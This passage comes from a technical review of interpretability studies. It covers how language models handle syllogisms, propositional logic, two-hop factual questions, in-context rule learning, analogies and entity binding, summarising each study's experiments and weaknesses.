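| Some A are B. All B are C. | Some A are C. | 43% | Yes | Yes |
| No A are B. All C are B. | No A are C. | 4% | No | No |

Kim and colleagues conclude that the circuit is necessary and sufficient wherever the model's accuracy is at least 60%. Only the first four forms in the table meet this condition, and none of them contains "no" or "not". In three of the four, the first premise starts with B, so the model has no earlier "A are B" to repeat. The form with 43% accuracy is the original syllogism with "some" instead of "all" in the first premise and the conclusion. For this form, the circuit is sufficient only in that it reproduces the full model's performance, which is worse than guessing.

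The circuit may also explain why accuracy is lowest, at 4% to 9%, on the three forms that have A before B in the first premise and C before B in the second. When the model reads C, the second B has not yet appeared, so the layer-11 head cannot attend to that B, and nothing at C's position counteracts the tendency to repeat.

Kim and colleagues found compatible patterns in Pythia-410M, Pythia-1B and Llama 3.2 1B, although Pythia-1B preferred the right letter on only 30% of symbolic problems. Two Qwen2.5 models, which got every symbolic problem right, suppress the middle term at the last token instead of at C. The researchers chose the suppression heads in these other models by hand, based on the heads' patching scores and positions.

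### Belief bias inside the models

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows from the premises. For example, the argument "All things with an engine need oil; cars need oil; therefore cars have engines" is invalid, even though its conclusion is true.

Kim and colleagues looked for this bias inside GPT-2 Medium by replacing the letters with words. Some syllogisms had true premises, such as "All men are humans. All humans are mortal." Others had a false premise, as in "All pilots are people. All people are blond." Removing the circuit reduced performance on both kinds. Keeping only the circuit restored much of the performance when the premises were true, but not when one was false. They suggest that other heads, which hold knowledge about the words, interfere with the reasoning.

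The failure shows that heads outside the circuit matter, but not that they interfere with it. If they only interfered with the right answer, averaging their outputs should have improved the result. Some of them must help the model rank "blond" above "people", or do more basic processing of word meaning that letters don't require.

A second experiment tests the bias more directly by changing the subject of the syllogism, which should not affect the choice between "mortal" and "humans". Replacing the subject with another word lowered the logit difference in favour of the right answer by 0.66 on average, while replacing a letter made almost no difference. The effect of replacing words varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.27, so knowledge about the subject seems to matter much more in some syllogisms than in others.

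Belief bias also appears in the answers of many other models. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026) tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms without examining their activations. Twelve did better when logic and believability agreed, with an average gap of 10.8 percentage points. The gap was under 2 points for the best models and up to 46.9 for weaker ones. These figures measure belief bias only roughly, because the researchers classed syllogisms with invented words such as "blargs" as unbelievable, although there are no existing beliefs about invented things to conflict with the logic.

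### Eleven rules in four models

The circuits in these two studies choose between letters. In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) instead had models evaluate expressions as true or false. The problems covered 11 types of rule, including double negation, distributivity and De Morgan's laws (for example, "not (A and B)" is equivalent to "not A or not B"). Some problems apply one rule, while others first define an intermediate variable. They tested Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-7B.

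Each pair of prompts usually differs in the truth value of one or more facts. If A is true and B is false, for example, "not A or not B" is true, but it becomes false if B is true. The researchers found four patterns:

- **Stages.** They replaced the activations for one part of the prompt with an average over the whole prompt, one layer at a time. Removing the facts did most damage in early layers, the expression in middle layers and the final query in late layers. The order remained the same when the expression came before the facts.
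- **Collection points.** Patching had the largest effects at a few tokens that end a part of the prompt, such as the truth value at the end of a fact or the last token of the expression.
- **Returning to the facts.** In the middle layers, the influence of a truth value moves to the mention of its variable. On harder problems, the original truth values also continue to matter in late layers. Across rules, difficulty and this late effect had an average correlation of 0.45.
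- **Specialised heads.** Some heads mark the boundaries between parts of the prompt, some gather information within a part, and others attend back to the words "True" and "False".

The evidence for the specialised heads is stronger in Qwen3-14B than in Llama or Mistral. When the facts came first, ablating the 64 most important fact-retrieval heads in Qwen3-14B reduced the probability of the right answer relative to the wrong one by 0.74, while ablating 64 heads without an assigned role changed it by only 0.04. In Llama, ablating any of the groups lowered accuracy to about the same level, and in Mistral, ablating random heads also greatly impaired performance. Chen and colleagues analysed only pairs where the model answered both prompts correctly, which was about 75% of pairs for the Qwen3 models with the facts first, but only 35% to 40% for Llama and Mistral.

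The findings match those of Hong and colleagues in that models collect information at particular tokens, and heads in the middle and late layers retrieve the relevant facts. The syllogism circuit also gathers information about the middle term at one position before passing it on. But Chen and colleagues' problems contain no competing rule, so they don't test the step of locating the right rule.

The studies differ more on MLPs. Chen and colleagues saw the same stages when they ablated only the MLPs, which suggests that MLPs contribute throughout. One reason may be that working out "not A or not B" takes more calculation than finding the letter of a relevant fact. Chen and colleagues did not determine what the MLPs calculate.

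### Do the models deduce?

The main evidence that the models use deduction is that the circuits work for different content. The letters in the problems are random, so the model cannot have memorised the answers. The locating heads find a rule wherever it appears in the prompt, and three models from two companies have the same four groups of heads. The model also moves from the question to a rule, then to the facts and a choice, which most people would describe as reasoning.

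Most of the evidence concerns how a model chooses a single token that is already in the prompt. The circuit that Hong and colleagues found explains how a model chooses "A" as the first word of a proof, which is the choice of a premise. They did not trace how the pretrained models conclude that C is true, which happens after the model has written the premise and the rule. For a problem with only "or" rules, a model can usually choose the premise by finding a variable in the rule that the facts list as true, without representing what "or" means. The heads in Gemma-2-27B that respond to "and" and "or" are the best sign in that study that a model takes the operator into account.

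The problems whose answers are true or false are harder to explain as copying. If A and B are both true, the right answer for "not A or not B" is "False". Neither fact has that value, so the model has to calculate it. However, the calculation may happen in the MLPs, which Chen and colleagues left unexplained. The models' mistakes also suggest that they don't apply the rules consistently. When the facts came first, Qwen3-14B solved every problem based on De Morgan's laws but only 54% of those based on "A and not A", which is false whatever A is.

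World knowledge also affects the result, but this doesn't rule out deduction, since people show belief bias too. Kim and colleagues think that language models learn mechanisms that transfer to new content but don't consist of abstract rules of logic.

The syllogism circuit could produce the correct answer just by suppressing the repeated letter. Middle-term corruption cannot distinguish this from deduction, because changing the second B removes both the repetition and the logical connection. An invalid syllogism could distinguish them, but Kim and colleagues tested only valid forms. For example, "All A are B. Some B are C." does not imply that all A are C, so B is the only correct way to complete "Therefore, all A are". A model that applies the rule should answer B, while one that suppresses the repeated letter should still answer C.

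## Questions that need two facts joined

The logic problems above state their premises in the prompt. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to retrieve two facts from its own weights and join them. Researchers write each fact as an entity, a relation and another entity:

(Imagine, performer, John Lennon)

(John Lennon, spouse, Yoko Ono)

A two-hop question joins two facts, (e₁, r₁, e₂) and (e₂, r₂, e₃). It names the first entity e₁ and both relations, and the answer is e₃. The bridge entity e₂, here John Lennon, appears in neither the question nor the answer. If we treat each relation as a function, e₃ = r₂(r₁(e₁)).

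A model can answer correctly without forming the bridge. The combined fact may have appeared in its training data, and the model may have stored "spouse of the performer" as a single relation. As in the Dallas example, it may link "Imagine" directly to Yoko Ono. Yoko Ono may also be its default answer to any question about a performer's spouse.

### Recalling the bridge and using it

*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) was the first large test of whether models take both steps. It tested three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 on 45,595 questions of 52 types. One was "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge linking the two facts is Stevie Wonder.

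To measure the first hop, they applied the logit lens at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and recorded the log probability of the first token of "Stevie Wonder". They then checked whether this recall score was higher than the score when the question instead mentioned the singer of "Thriller" or a plagiarist of "Superstition". If the description made no difference, the score would be higher half the time.

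For the second hop, they compared the model's output with its output when the question names the bridge, as in "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". Their consistency score measures how similar the two probability distributions p and q are, using the cross-entropy H:

consistency = −½ · [H(p, q) + H(q, p)]

They moved the activation slightly in the direction that raises the recall score fastest, and checked whether consistency also rose. Here too, chance is 50%. These are the results at the best layer:

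| Test | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall is higher than with another song | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| Recall is higher than with another relation | 63% | 64% | 76% |
| More recall raises consistency | 64% | 65% | 61% |

The evidence for the first hop is stronger, and it grows with model size. The 7B model passed both tests on 46% of questions when the song changed and 38% when the relation changed, compared with 25% by chance. Yang and colleagues connect the flat second-hop results to an earlier finding by Press and colleagues (2023) that the compositionality gap did not shrink in larger models. This gap is how often a model can answer both parts of a question but not the whole.

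The percentages count any increase, however small, so 71% doesn't mean the model identified the singer in 71% of questions. The second-hop test changes only one activation in one layer, so it can miss a step that the model spreads over several layers, which may happen more in larger models.

The results varied greatly with the type of question. In the 70B model, 12 of the 52 types passed both tests more than 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) when the first entity changed. The paper's abstract gives this figure as more than 80% of prompts, but 80% is the threshold for a single hop.

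### Where the bridge appears

The logit lens reads an activation as a single token and often fails in early layers. *Patchscopes* (2024) introduced a more general framework in which the model itself can put an activation into words. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) applied it to two-hop questions in *Hopping Too Late*:

1. They ran the model on "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" and saved the activation at "Imagine" from one layer.
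2. They ran it on an unrelated prompt that describes Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung in a few words each and ends with the placeholder "x".
3. They replaced the activation at "x" with the saved one and let the model continue.

If the model went on to write about John Lennon, the researchers concluded that the saved activation encoded him. They inserted the activation at each target layer in turn, generated three continuations per layer, and counted the bridge entity as present if any continuation named it. The logit lens is roughly the special case of this method in which the saved activation is inserted after the last layer.

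Patchscopes shares a weakness with powerful probes. An activation inserted into an early layer still passes through the rest of the network, so the model may work out "John Lennon" during the second run. The method may therefore place the bridge entity at too early a layer.

Biran and colleagues tested six models on a set of 82,020 questions, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". For each model, they removed questions it could still answer with part of the prompt missing, for example if it answered "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is". They then compared the questions the model got right with those it got wrong despite knowing both facts separately.

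When the models answered correctly, the bridge appeared at "Imagine" in 46% to 75% of cases, and the answer appeared at the last token in 71% to 86%. In the 32-layer Llama 2 7B, the bridge first appeared at layer 8.9 on average and the answer at layer 16.2. In between, information moved from "Imagine" to the last token. Blocking attention between the two positions could change the answer, which is one sign of this movement.

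This order suggests why models fail. If a model identifies the bridge, Lennon, only in a late layer, it may already have passed the layers that could look up his spouse. The later layers may not store that fact, as in the small models trained on invented facts.

### Feeding later activations back

To test this explanation, Biran and colleagues introduced back-patching. They saved an activation from a later layer, ran the same prompt again, and inserted the activation at the same position in an earlier layer. The model could then process it with layers it had already passed. They tried this both at the end of the first entity ("Imagine") and at the last token of the prompt:

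| Model | Layers | Bridge first appears, right answers | Bridge first appears, failures | Failures repaired at first entity | Failures repaired at last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 32% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 66% | 56% |
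| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 63% | 62% |

A failure counted as repaired if any combination of layers produced the right answer. A 32-layer model has 496 combinations, so some repairs may be luck, and nobody would know in advance which one to use. But the successes followed a pattern in Llama 2 13B, where the patches that worked at the last token mostly moved activations from upper layers to lower ones, as the explanation predicts.

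The evidence on timing is weaker. In four of the six models, the bridge appeared later when the model failed, but the difference was only 0.2 layers in Llama 2 7B. In the other two models, it appeared slightly earlier. Back-patching also doesn't show which hop needed the extra layers. At the first entity, it worked best with activations from lower layers, and Biran and colleagues think these patches let the model retry the first hop.

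### A bridge that is missing, too weak or too strong

An earlier study, *Memory Injections*, attributed failures to the first hop. Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-2 prompts such as "The largest coral reef system in the world is located off the coast of" and suggested that the model fails to recall the Great Barrier Reef. They converted the missing name into a vector using the model's output matrix, multiplied it by a chosen strength and added it to the output of one attention layer.

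At the best layer and strength, this raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 45% in GPT-2 Small and 68% in GPT-2 Large on 106 handwritten prompts. On 1,000 automatically generated prompts, the increases were 424% and 204%, but the starting probabilities averaged only about 0.1% and 0.2%, so the right answer usually remained very unlikely. Common words chosen at random mostly lowered the probability, though in GPT-2 Large they raised it by up to 18% on the generated prompts. The name of the reef clearly helps, but perhaps only because it is associated with Australia, so the experiment doesn't establish that the name's absence caused the failure.

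Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs*, classified the errors of Llama 2 7B on 200 two-hop questions where it knew both facts:

| Error | Question | Model's answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at the bridge | Head of state of the country where the artist ORLAN is a citizen | France | 36% |
| Loses the bridge | Nationality of the performer of "I Feel Love" | United Kingdom or Italy | 15% |
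| Answers with something related to the bridge | Capital of the country where "Work from Home" originated | Los Angeles or New York | 14% |
| Takes a shortcut | Home country of the sport associated with Giorgio Chinaglia | Italy | 12% |

Li and colleagues used the logit lens to look for the bridge, the intermediate answer that links the two facts. In the examples they examined, the bridge did not appear, appeared too weakly or appeared only in the last layer. When they edited activations to remove it, the right answer became less probable. They concluded that models fail because they form the bridge badly or do not use it properly.

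To find the components responsible, they then ran the model on a two-hop question and replaced one component's output with its output on the one-hop question that names the bridge. Replacing the attention output in layers 18 and 19 had a large effect. Their repair, CREME, edits the output matrix of one of these attention layers so that the two-hop question produces the output of the one-hop question. They report that this also helps with paraphrases and with other questions that share the first fact. Like memory injection, CREME needs someone to supply the bridge, here through the one-hop question.

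Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025) reached a nearly opposite diagnosis in *Back Attention*. They studied prompts such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is". The model processes "mother" before "spouse", so its activations at "mother" are the same as for "Mozart's mother is", and the upper layers there already promote "Maria". Copying this information to the last token strengthens "Maria" as well as the right answer, "Leopold".

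On 568 questions about people, such as who the spouse of Mozart's mother was, Llama 2 7B gave the right answer 52.3% of the time and the bridge (the intermediate person, here the mother) 42.4% of the time. In the other 5.3%, it skipped the first relation and named Mozart's own spouse, for example. Yu and colleagues traced which layers and positions raised the scores of the answers. The position of "mother" had more influence when the model wrongly answered with the bridge. In these cases, the last token collected the information around layer 28, leaving only layers 28 to 31 for the second hop. Those layers raised the score of the right answer, but they raised the bridge's score more. This partly supports the idea that the bridge comes too late, although the upper layers evidently hold some of the knowledge needed for the second hop.

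Back attention lets an early layer attend to later-layer activations from a first pass through the model, which then runs again. The researchers added it to layer 6 and trained only the new weights. Accuracy on two-hop questions rose from 11.5% to 47.8% in Llama 3 8B and from 8.8% to 40.1% in Mistral-7B. In one example, back attention carried information from layers 27–30 at the word "mother" back to layer 6 at the last token. Because the comparison is with the original models, some of the improvement may come from training on the task.

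### Factual shortcuts

To name the country where Giorgio Chinaglia's sport originated, a model should connect him to football and football to England. Instead, the model links him directly to Italy and gets the answer wrong. Such shortcuts often lead to the right answer, so test scores overstate how well the model joins two facts.

Pan and colleagues describe evidence that joining two facts looks different inside a model from taking a shortcut. Using Patchscopes, researchers found the bridge entity that connects the facts when the model joined them, but not on questions prone to shortcuts. Pan and colleagues also report that performance drops by nearly a factor of three when shortcut-prone questions are removed. Researchers studying model editing have traced some shortcuts to neurons that link the first entity directly to the answer.

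*Hopping Too Late* removed questions that a model could answer with part of the prompt missing. This filter catches default guesses and direct associations, but it can miss a combined fact memorised whole. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) also removed questions whose entities occur together in text. On the resulting dataset, SOCRATES, models joined some kinds of facts well and others badly, and they did far better when they wrote out their steps. This suggests that the models had the facts stored and could join them, but often failed to join them internally.

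### Retraining the upper layers

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied eight-layer transformers trained on invented facts, like those in the earlier work on grokked composition. They confirmed that the models could join new pairs of facts only if the second fact had already appeared as a second hop in training.

To find out what the upper layers learn from an isolated fact, they fitted a linear map from the activation at the relation in layer 5 to the activation at the same position in the last layer. For one-hop questions, the fit was nearly perfect, which suggests that the answer is present by layer 5 and the upper layers only convert it into an output. For two-hop questions, the fit was much worse, because the upper layers still have to combine the bridge with the second relation. Training on an isolated fact doesn't train the upper layers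 to do this.

Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation by training only the upper layers on the isolated facts, giving them activations for the entity and relation instead of words. This substantially improved accuracy on questions whose second fact was isolated, even though the extra training contained no two-hop questions. The result is good evidence that the upper layers were the bottleneck, but it doesn't show whether they lacked a copy of the fact, as in the earlier explanation of grokked composition, or had not learned to look it up from an activation.

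Their other repair is a looped model, which applies the same four layers twice, so the second hop can use the weights that already store the isolated facts. The activation for the bridge entity also became much more like the one the model forms when it reads the entity's name. The cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, rose from about 0 to 0.81.

| Looped model and data | Only the second fact isolated | Both facts isolated |
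|---|---|---|
| GPT-style, invented facts | 97% | 84% |
| Llama-style, invented facts | 83% | 54% |
| GPT-style, facts from Wikidata | 79% | 66% |
| Llama-style, facts from Wikidata | 74% | 62% |

The standard model scored near chance on both kinds of question about invented facts. The Wikidata results show that looping also works on natural language, but they don't show how often isolated facts cause failures in large pretrained models.

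### Comparing the explanations

| Explanation | Best evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge comes too late | Back-patching repairs 32% to 66% of failures | The bridge is not consistently later in failures |
| The model forms or uses the bridge poorly | Removing the bridge lowers the probability of the answer, and supplying it helps | The repairs put in information that the model was supposed to find |
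| The bridge competes with the answer | The model often answers with the bridge itself | A model that stops after the first hop would make the same error |
| The upper layers can't perform the second lookup | Retraining only those layers improves accuracy | The direct evidence comes from small models |

Late resolution and layer mismatch are compatible explanations. Resolving the bridge entity late does little harm if the remaining layers can still look up the second fact, as they can in a looped model. Back-patching, back attention and looping all return later activations to earlier layers, so their success supports both.

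The disagreement over whether the bridge is too weak or too strong is harder to settle. Strengthening the bridge should help if it is too weak and may hurt if it is too strong. When Yang and colleagues strengthened it, the output moved towards the one-hop answer about 60% of the time and away from it the rest of the time, so both problems may occur. The wording of the question also matters. In "the spouse of the performer of Imagine", the model has processed both relations by the time it reaches "Imagine", whereas in "Mozart's mother's spouse" it has to form the bridge before it reaches "spouse".

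Results from much larger models point to the lookup of stored facts as a major obstacle. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models with written reasoning turned off. The models answered only 37% to 64% of two-hop questions from memory, although they had learned every fact. When the prompt supplied the facts under invented names, they answered at least 94% correctly on chains of up to three facts. Attention in a late layer can fetch a fact from the prompt even if that layer's weights don't store it. Competition from the bridge could arise in both settings, so it seems unlikely to explain most of the difference.

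Models also have to learn to join facts from the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models on a question that gives three birth years and three statements linking people born in the same year. Even with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training data, no model reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing.

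## Inducing rules, drawing analogies and tracking who holds or believes what

A prompt can contain everything a model needs for its answer, such as a few examples of a rule, an incomplete analogy, or a story about who put what where. The model must then use relations it may never have seen in training, such as that Ann has the pie. Research on these tasks focuses on attention heads because they carry information from earlier tokens to the end of the prompt.

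### Induction heads

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. Suppose a text mentions "Doctor Quill" and later reaches "Doctor" again, and that each word is one token. Two heads in different layers work together:

1. The earlier head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of "Quill" also records that "Doctor" came before it.
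2. At the second "Doctor", the induction head looks for a position that records "Doctor" as the preceding token. It attends to "Quill" and raises the score of "Quill" as the next token.

Induction heads work even for tokens that never occur together in the training data. Researchers can therefore identify them by giving the model 50 random tokens twice in a row and measuring how strongly each head, during the repeat, attends to the token that followed the current one the first time.

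*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) argued that these heads also play a major role in general in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from the prompt without any change to its weights. Literal copying can't be the whole explanation, because the right answer after "hot: cold, tall: short, big:" is "small", which appears nowhere in the prompt.

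### Function vectors

*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) proposed another mechanism, in which certain heads produce a vector that represents the task itself. To extract one for the task of giving opposites, researchers average each head's output over many prompts that demonstrate it. They then shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer shows the task, and set one head at a time to its average:

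function-vector score = P(right answer with the head set to its average) − P(right answer without the change)

The function vector is the sum of the highest-scoring heads' average outputs. When researchers add it to the residual stream on a prompt with no useful examples, the model performs the task. The vector must influence what the model does with the word rather than contain the answer, because the same vector has to work for both "big" and "fast".

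Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested this in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They added function vectors about a third of the way through each model, on prompts with shuffled answers. Averaged over 40 tasks, this recovered most of the accuracy the models had with proper examples, except in Pythia 2.8B.

### Which heads learn from examples?

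Yin and Steinhardt also compared the top 2% of heads by induction score with the top 2% by function-vector score. The two sets did not overlap in seven of the 12 models, and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the other five. The scores were still related, since a typical function-vector head ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Removing the top induction heads could therefore also remove some of the function-vector mechanism.

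To separate the effects of the two kinds of heads, they removed induction heads while keeping the top function-vector heads, then did the reverse, and measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the induction heads lowered accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing the function-vector heads lowered it greatly.

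The results conflict with the 2022 study largely because Olsson and colleagues used a different measure, which was how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. By that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in most of the models Yin and Steinhardt tested, although the gap narrowed as the models grew. Earlier studies also used very small models. In the smallest model Yin and Steinhardt tested, with 70 million parameters, both kinds of head mattered about equally for accuracy.

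The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because researchers select them by their effect on answers to example-based tasks but select induction heads by where they attend in random text. Yin and Steinhardt scored the heads on different tasks from the ones used for evaluation, which prevents overfitting to particular tasks but does not remove this difference in selection methods.

Induction may still be important during training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started out as induction heads, but none became induction heads later. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex mechanism. They also consider that these heads might do both jobs throughout, but this fits poorly with the damage caused by removing function-vector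 heads that have low induction scores.

### Rules about arbitrary tokens

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) used a task made of random tokens. Associations between words, which help a model find opposites and capitals, don't help here. The model reads two examples of a rule, such as "dog sky dog" and "pen car pen", then has to complete "ink egg". The answer is "ink" under this rule, called ABA, but would be "egg" under ABB, as in "dog sky sky". Llama 3 70B got 95% of such problems right.

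Yang and colleagues proposed that three groups of heads solve the task:

1. Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, attend from the third token of each example to the matching token before it. They record whether the third token plays the role of A or B.
2. Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, continue the pattern of roles and predict that an A, say, comes next.
3. Retrieval heads, in later layers, find the token that plays this role in the unfinished example, here "ink".

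To test whether attention heads carry a token's role or the token itself, the researchers patched head outputs between prompts in which the same token has different roles. In "dog sky dog", the last "dog" is an A, and in "sky dog dog" it is a B. The ABA prompt ended with the unfinished example "ink egg" and the ABB prompt with "egg ink", so the answer to both was "ink". If a head carries the role, moving its output from the ABB prompt to the ABA prompt should produce "egg", which is the answer to neither prompt. A small set of heads in early and middle layers shifted the scores toward "egg".

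Removing the highest-scoring heads of any of the three types quickly brought the probability of the right answer close to zero. When the researchers removed low-scoring heads from the same layers instead, they had to remove almost all the heads in the model to cause the same drop.

The symbolic induction heads were largely the same heads that produce function vectors. Across all heads, symbolic induction scores had a correlation of 0.82 with function vector scores, compared with 0.13 with ordinary induction scores. This fits Yin and Steinhardt's finding that ordinary induction heads contribute little to learning from examples.

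Yang and colleagues see the result as evidence that neural networks can develop their own form of symbol processing. The symbols are imperfect, since the outputs of the first two groups also carry some information about the particular tokens. They are also very simple. The researchers say the abstraction heads copy a token's relative position within its example, so "A" may mean little more than "the first slot". The tests cover two rules in one model, and the patching and ablation results each come from 20 prompts.

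In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small transformers from scratch on nearly the same task. These models also developed symbol abstraction heads, but had no symbolic induction or retrieval heads. Instead, they stored the two tokens of the unfinished example in separate subspaces of the residual stream, and rotated these subspaces under only one of the two rules, so that the right token ended up where the output layer reads. Networks can therefore solve the same task in more than one way, as with modular addition.

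Li and Webb then asked what makes a model learn roles. They averaged the activations at the third token for each rule, subtracted one average and added the other, and counted how often the model's answer flipped to the opposite rule's.

| What varied in training | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Number of examples, from 200 to 100,000 | From near 0% to 100% |
| Vocabulary of 50, 100, and 500 or more tokens | 0%, 5%, close to 100% |
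| Number of rules, from 2 to 10, with 100 tokens | From 5% to 95% |
| Share of tokens that only ever play one role, from 0% to 100% | From 98% to near 0% |

With 100 tokens and two rules, the models had a low flip rate but still answered new problems correctly by relying on statistics about individual tokens. When training continued much longer, the flip rate rose sharply, much as in grokking.

The architecture made little difference. Flip rates stayed at 90% or higher when Li and Webb removed transformer features that seem useful for processing symbols, and even plain MLPs, which have no attention, showed the same signs. Li and Webb conclude that varied data is the main cause. This result also weakens the flip rate as evidence of symbol processing, because any network that learns the rule from varied data may need a direction that represents it.

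### Analogies

Completing an analogy such as "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to" also requires stored knowledge. The model has to find the relation in the first pair ("written by") and apply it to *1984*. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Analogies*, studied this in Llama 2 13B, Gemma 7B and Qwen2.5 14B. They kept only analogies for which the model could recall both facts, and dropped those it could complete without the first pair or without "Jane Austen". For each model, they then compared 500 analogies it got right with 500 it got wrong.

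They first stopped the last token from attending to particular earlier positions. Blocking "*Persuasion*" had little effect, but blocking "Jane Austen" or "*1984*" in the middle and upper layers often changed the answer. When the model got the analogy wrong, blocking the word "as" in the early and middle layers also had a strong effect, which suggests that something goes wrong as the relation passes from one pair to the other.

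Using Patchscopes, Lee and colleagues decoded facts about the individual entities equally well whether the model succeeded or failed, but they decoded the relation much less often when it failed. This is only moderate evidence about the relation, because the decoding prompts name the other member of the pair, as in "*Persuasion* is to x", which makes it easier for the model to work out "author of" during the decoding run.

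The researchers tried to repair failed analogies by replacing the activations for the first pair with activations from an analogy the model had solved. This changed the output in at most 38.4% of cases. Patching around the linking word then corrected up to 38.1% of the rest. Even if both maximum figures applied to the same model, about 38% of failures would remain. Lee and colleagues contrast this with people, who usually struggle to find the relation but apply it fairly easily.

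They also tested whether models can match stories with the same underlying structure, such as one where someone misses a train but meets an old friend and one where someone is injured but comes back stronger. The tokens of the two stories aligned more closely inside the model when it chose the right match. This is a correlation, as the researchers did not change the alignment to see whether the choice also changed.

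*Feature Resemblance* (2026) analyses a minimal transformer-style model and defines an analogical argument as inferring that two entities that share some properties probably share another. *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) studies analogy through relational reasoning in models that take images as well as text. In Gemma-4-26B, a few attention heads accounted for nearly all of the effect. Zeroing the three strongest reduced the accuracy of direct answers to chance, but the model got everything right again when it wrote out its reasoning.

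### Keeping pairs apart

Given the prompt "Ann has the pie and Bob has the jam," a model must use its activations to keep track of who has which food, because its weights cannot store this information. This is known as the binding problem, which also arises for objects in images.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied it mainly in LLaMA 30B, with texts that place Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They proposed that the model attaches a binding ID, a kind of tag, to both members of each pair:

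activation at "Alice" = vector for Alice + person tag 1

activation at "France" = vector for France + country tag 1

Bob and Thailand get the tags numbered 2. When the question asks about Bob, the model looks for the country whose tag matches his.

For the swap experiment, they averaged the activations for first and second countries over many texts. The difference between the averages is the difference between the tags, because the countries themselves average out. They added this difference to the activation at "France" and subtracted it from the one at "Thailand", which should exchange the tags and leave the countries in place. They did the same for the people, and measured how often the model still answered according to the original text:

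| Tags exchanged | Asked about the first person | Asked about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| People | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Scores near zero mean that the model consistently placed Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris, since random guessing would have scored around 0.5. Swapping both sets of tags makes the original pairs match again. Random vectors of the same kind left accuracy at 0.97 or above.

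Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model of the Pythia and LLaMA families, though they also describe a question-answering task that the model solves by another mechanism. These tags reflect the order of the pairs but not their exact location. When the researchers swapped the position information of the two people or of the two countries, the answers hardly changed.

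### Three ways to retrieve an item

A pair's position in the list works well as a tag when there are two or three pairs. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested lists of up to 20 groups in nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and distinguished three ways a model can find what Ann loves after reading "Ann loves pie". The positional mechanism uses Ann's place in the list, so if she came second, it retrieves the second food. The lexical mechanism retrieves the food bound to the word "Ann". The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer that leads directly to "pie".

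The third is needed for questions such as "Who loves pie?". Attention only draws on earlier tokens, and "pie" comes after "Ann", so the activation at "Ann" can't record which food she loves. The model needs some other way to point back to her.

All three usually give the same answer, so the researchers designed pairs of prompts for which they differ:

- Original: "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?"
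- Alternative: "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?"

Researchers copied the last token's activation from the alternative prompt to the original, at a layer where the model has encoded what to look for but has not yet retrieved it.

| What the copied activation carries | New answer |
|---|---|
| Position: the second pair | jam |
| The word in the question: Ann | ale |
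| A pointer to the answer: pie | pie |
| Nothing relevant | tea |

In Gemma-2-2B, position almost entirely determined the answer for the first and last groups in a list of 20, but it accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle, where the positional signal was blurred and often led to a neighbouring group. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms were sharper and compensated for this blurring. The model relied on the lexical mechanism mainly when the requested item came last in its group, and on the reflexive one when it came first.

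The answer "pie" could also mean that the patch had copied the finished answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore changed the alternative prompt so that its answer was "cod", which does not occur in the original prompt. The model did not answer "cod". This is the expected result if the activation held a pointer, because the pointer would have nothing to point to in the original prompt. When the same patch was applied one layer later, the model did answer "cod", so the earlier result was not due to a general inability to name foods absent from the text.

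They then combined the mechanisms in a formula for the score of each group i:

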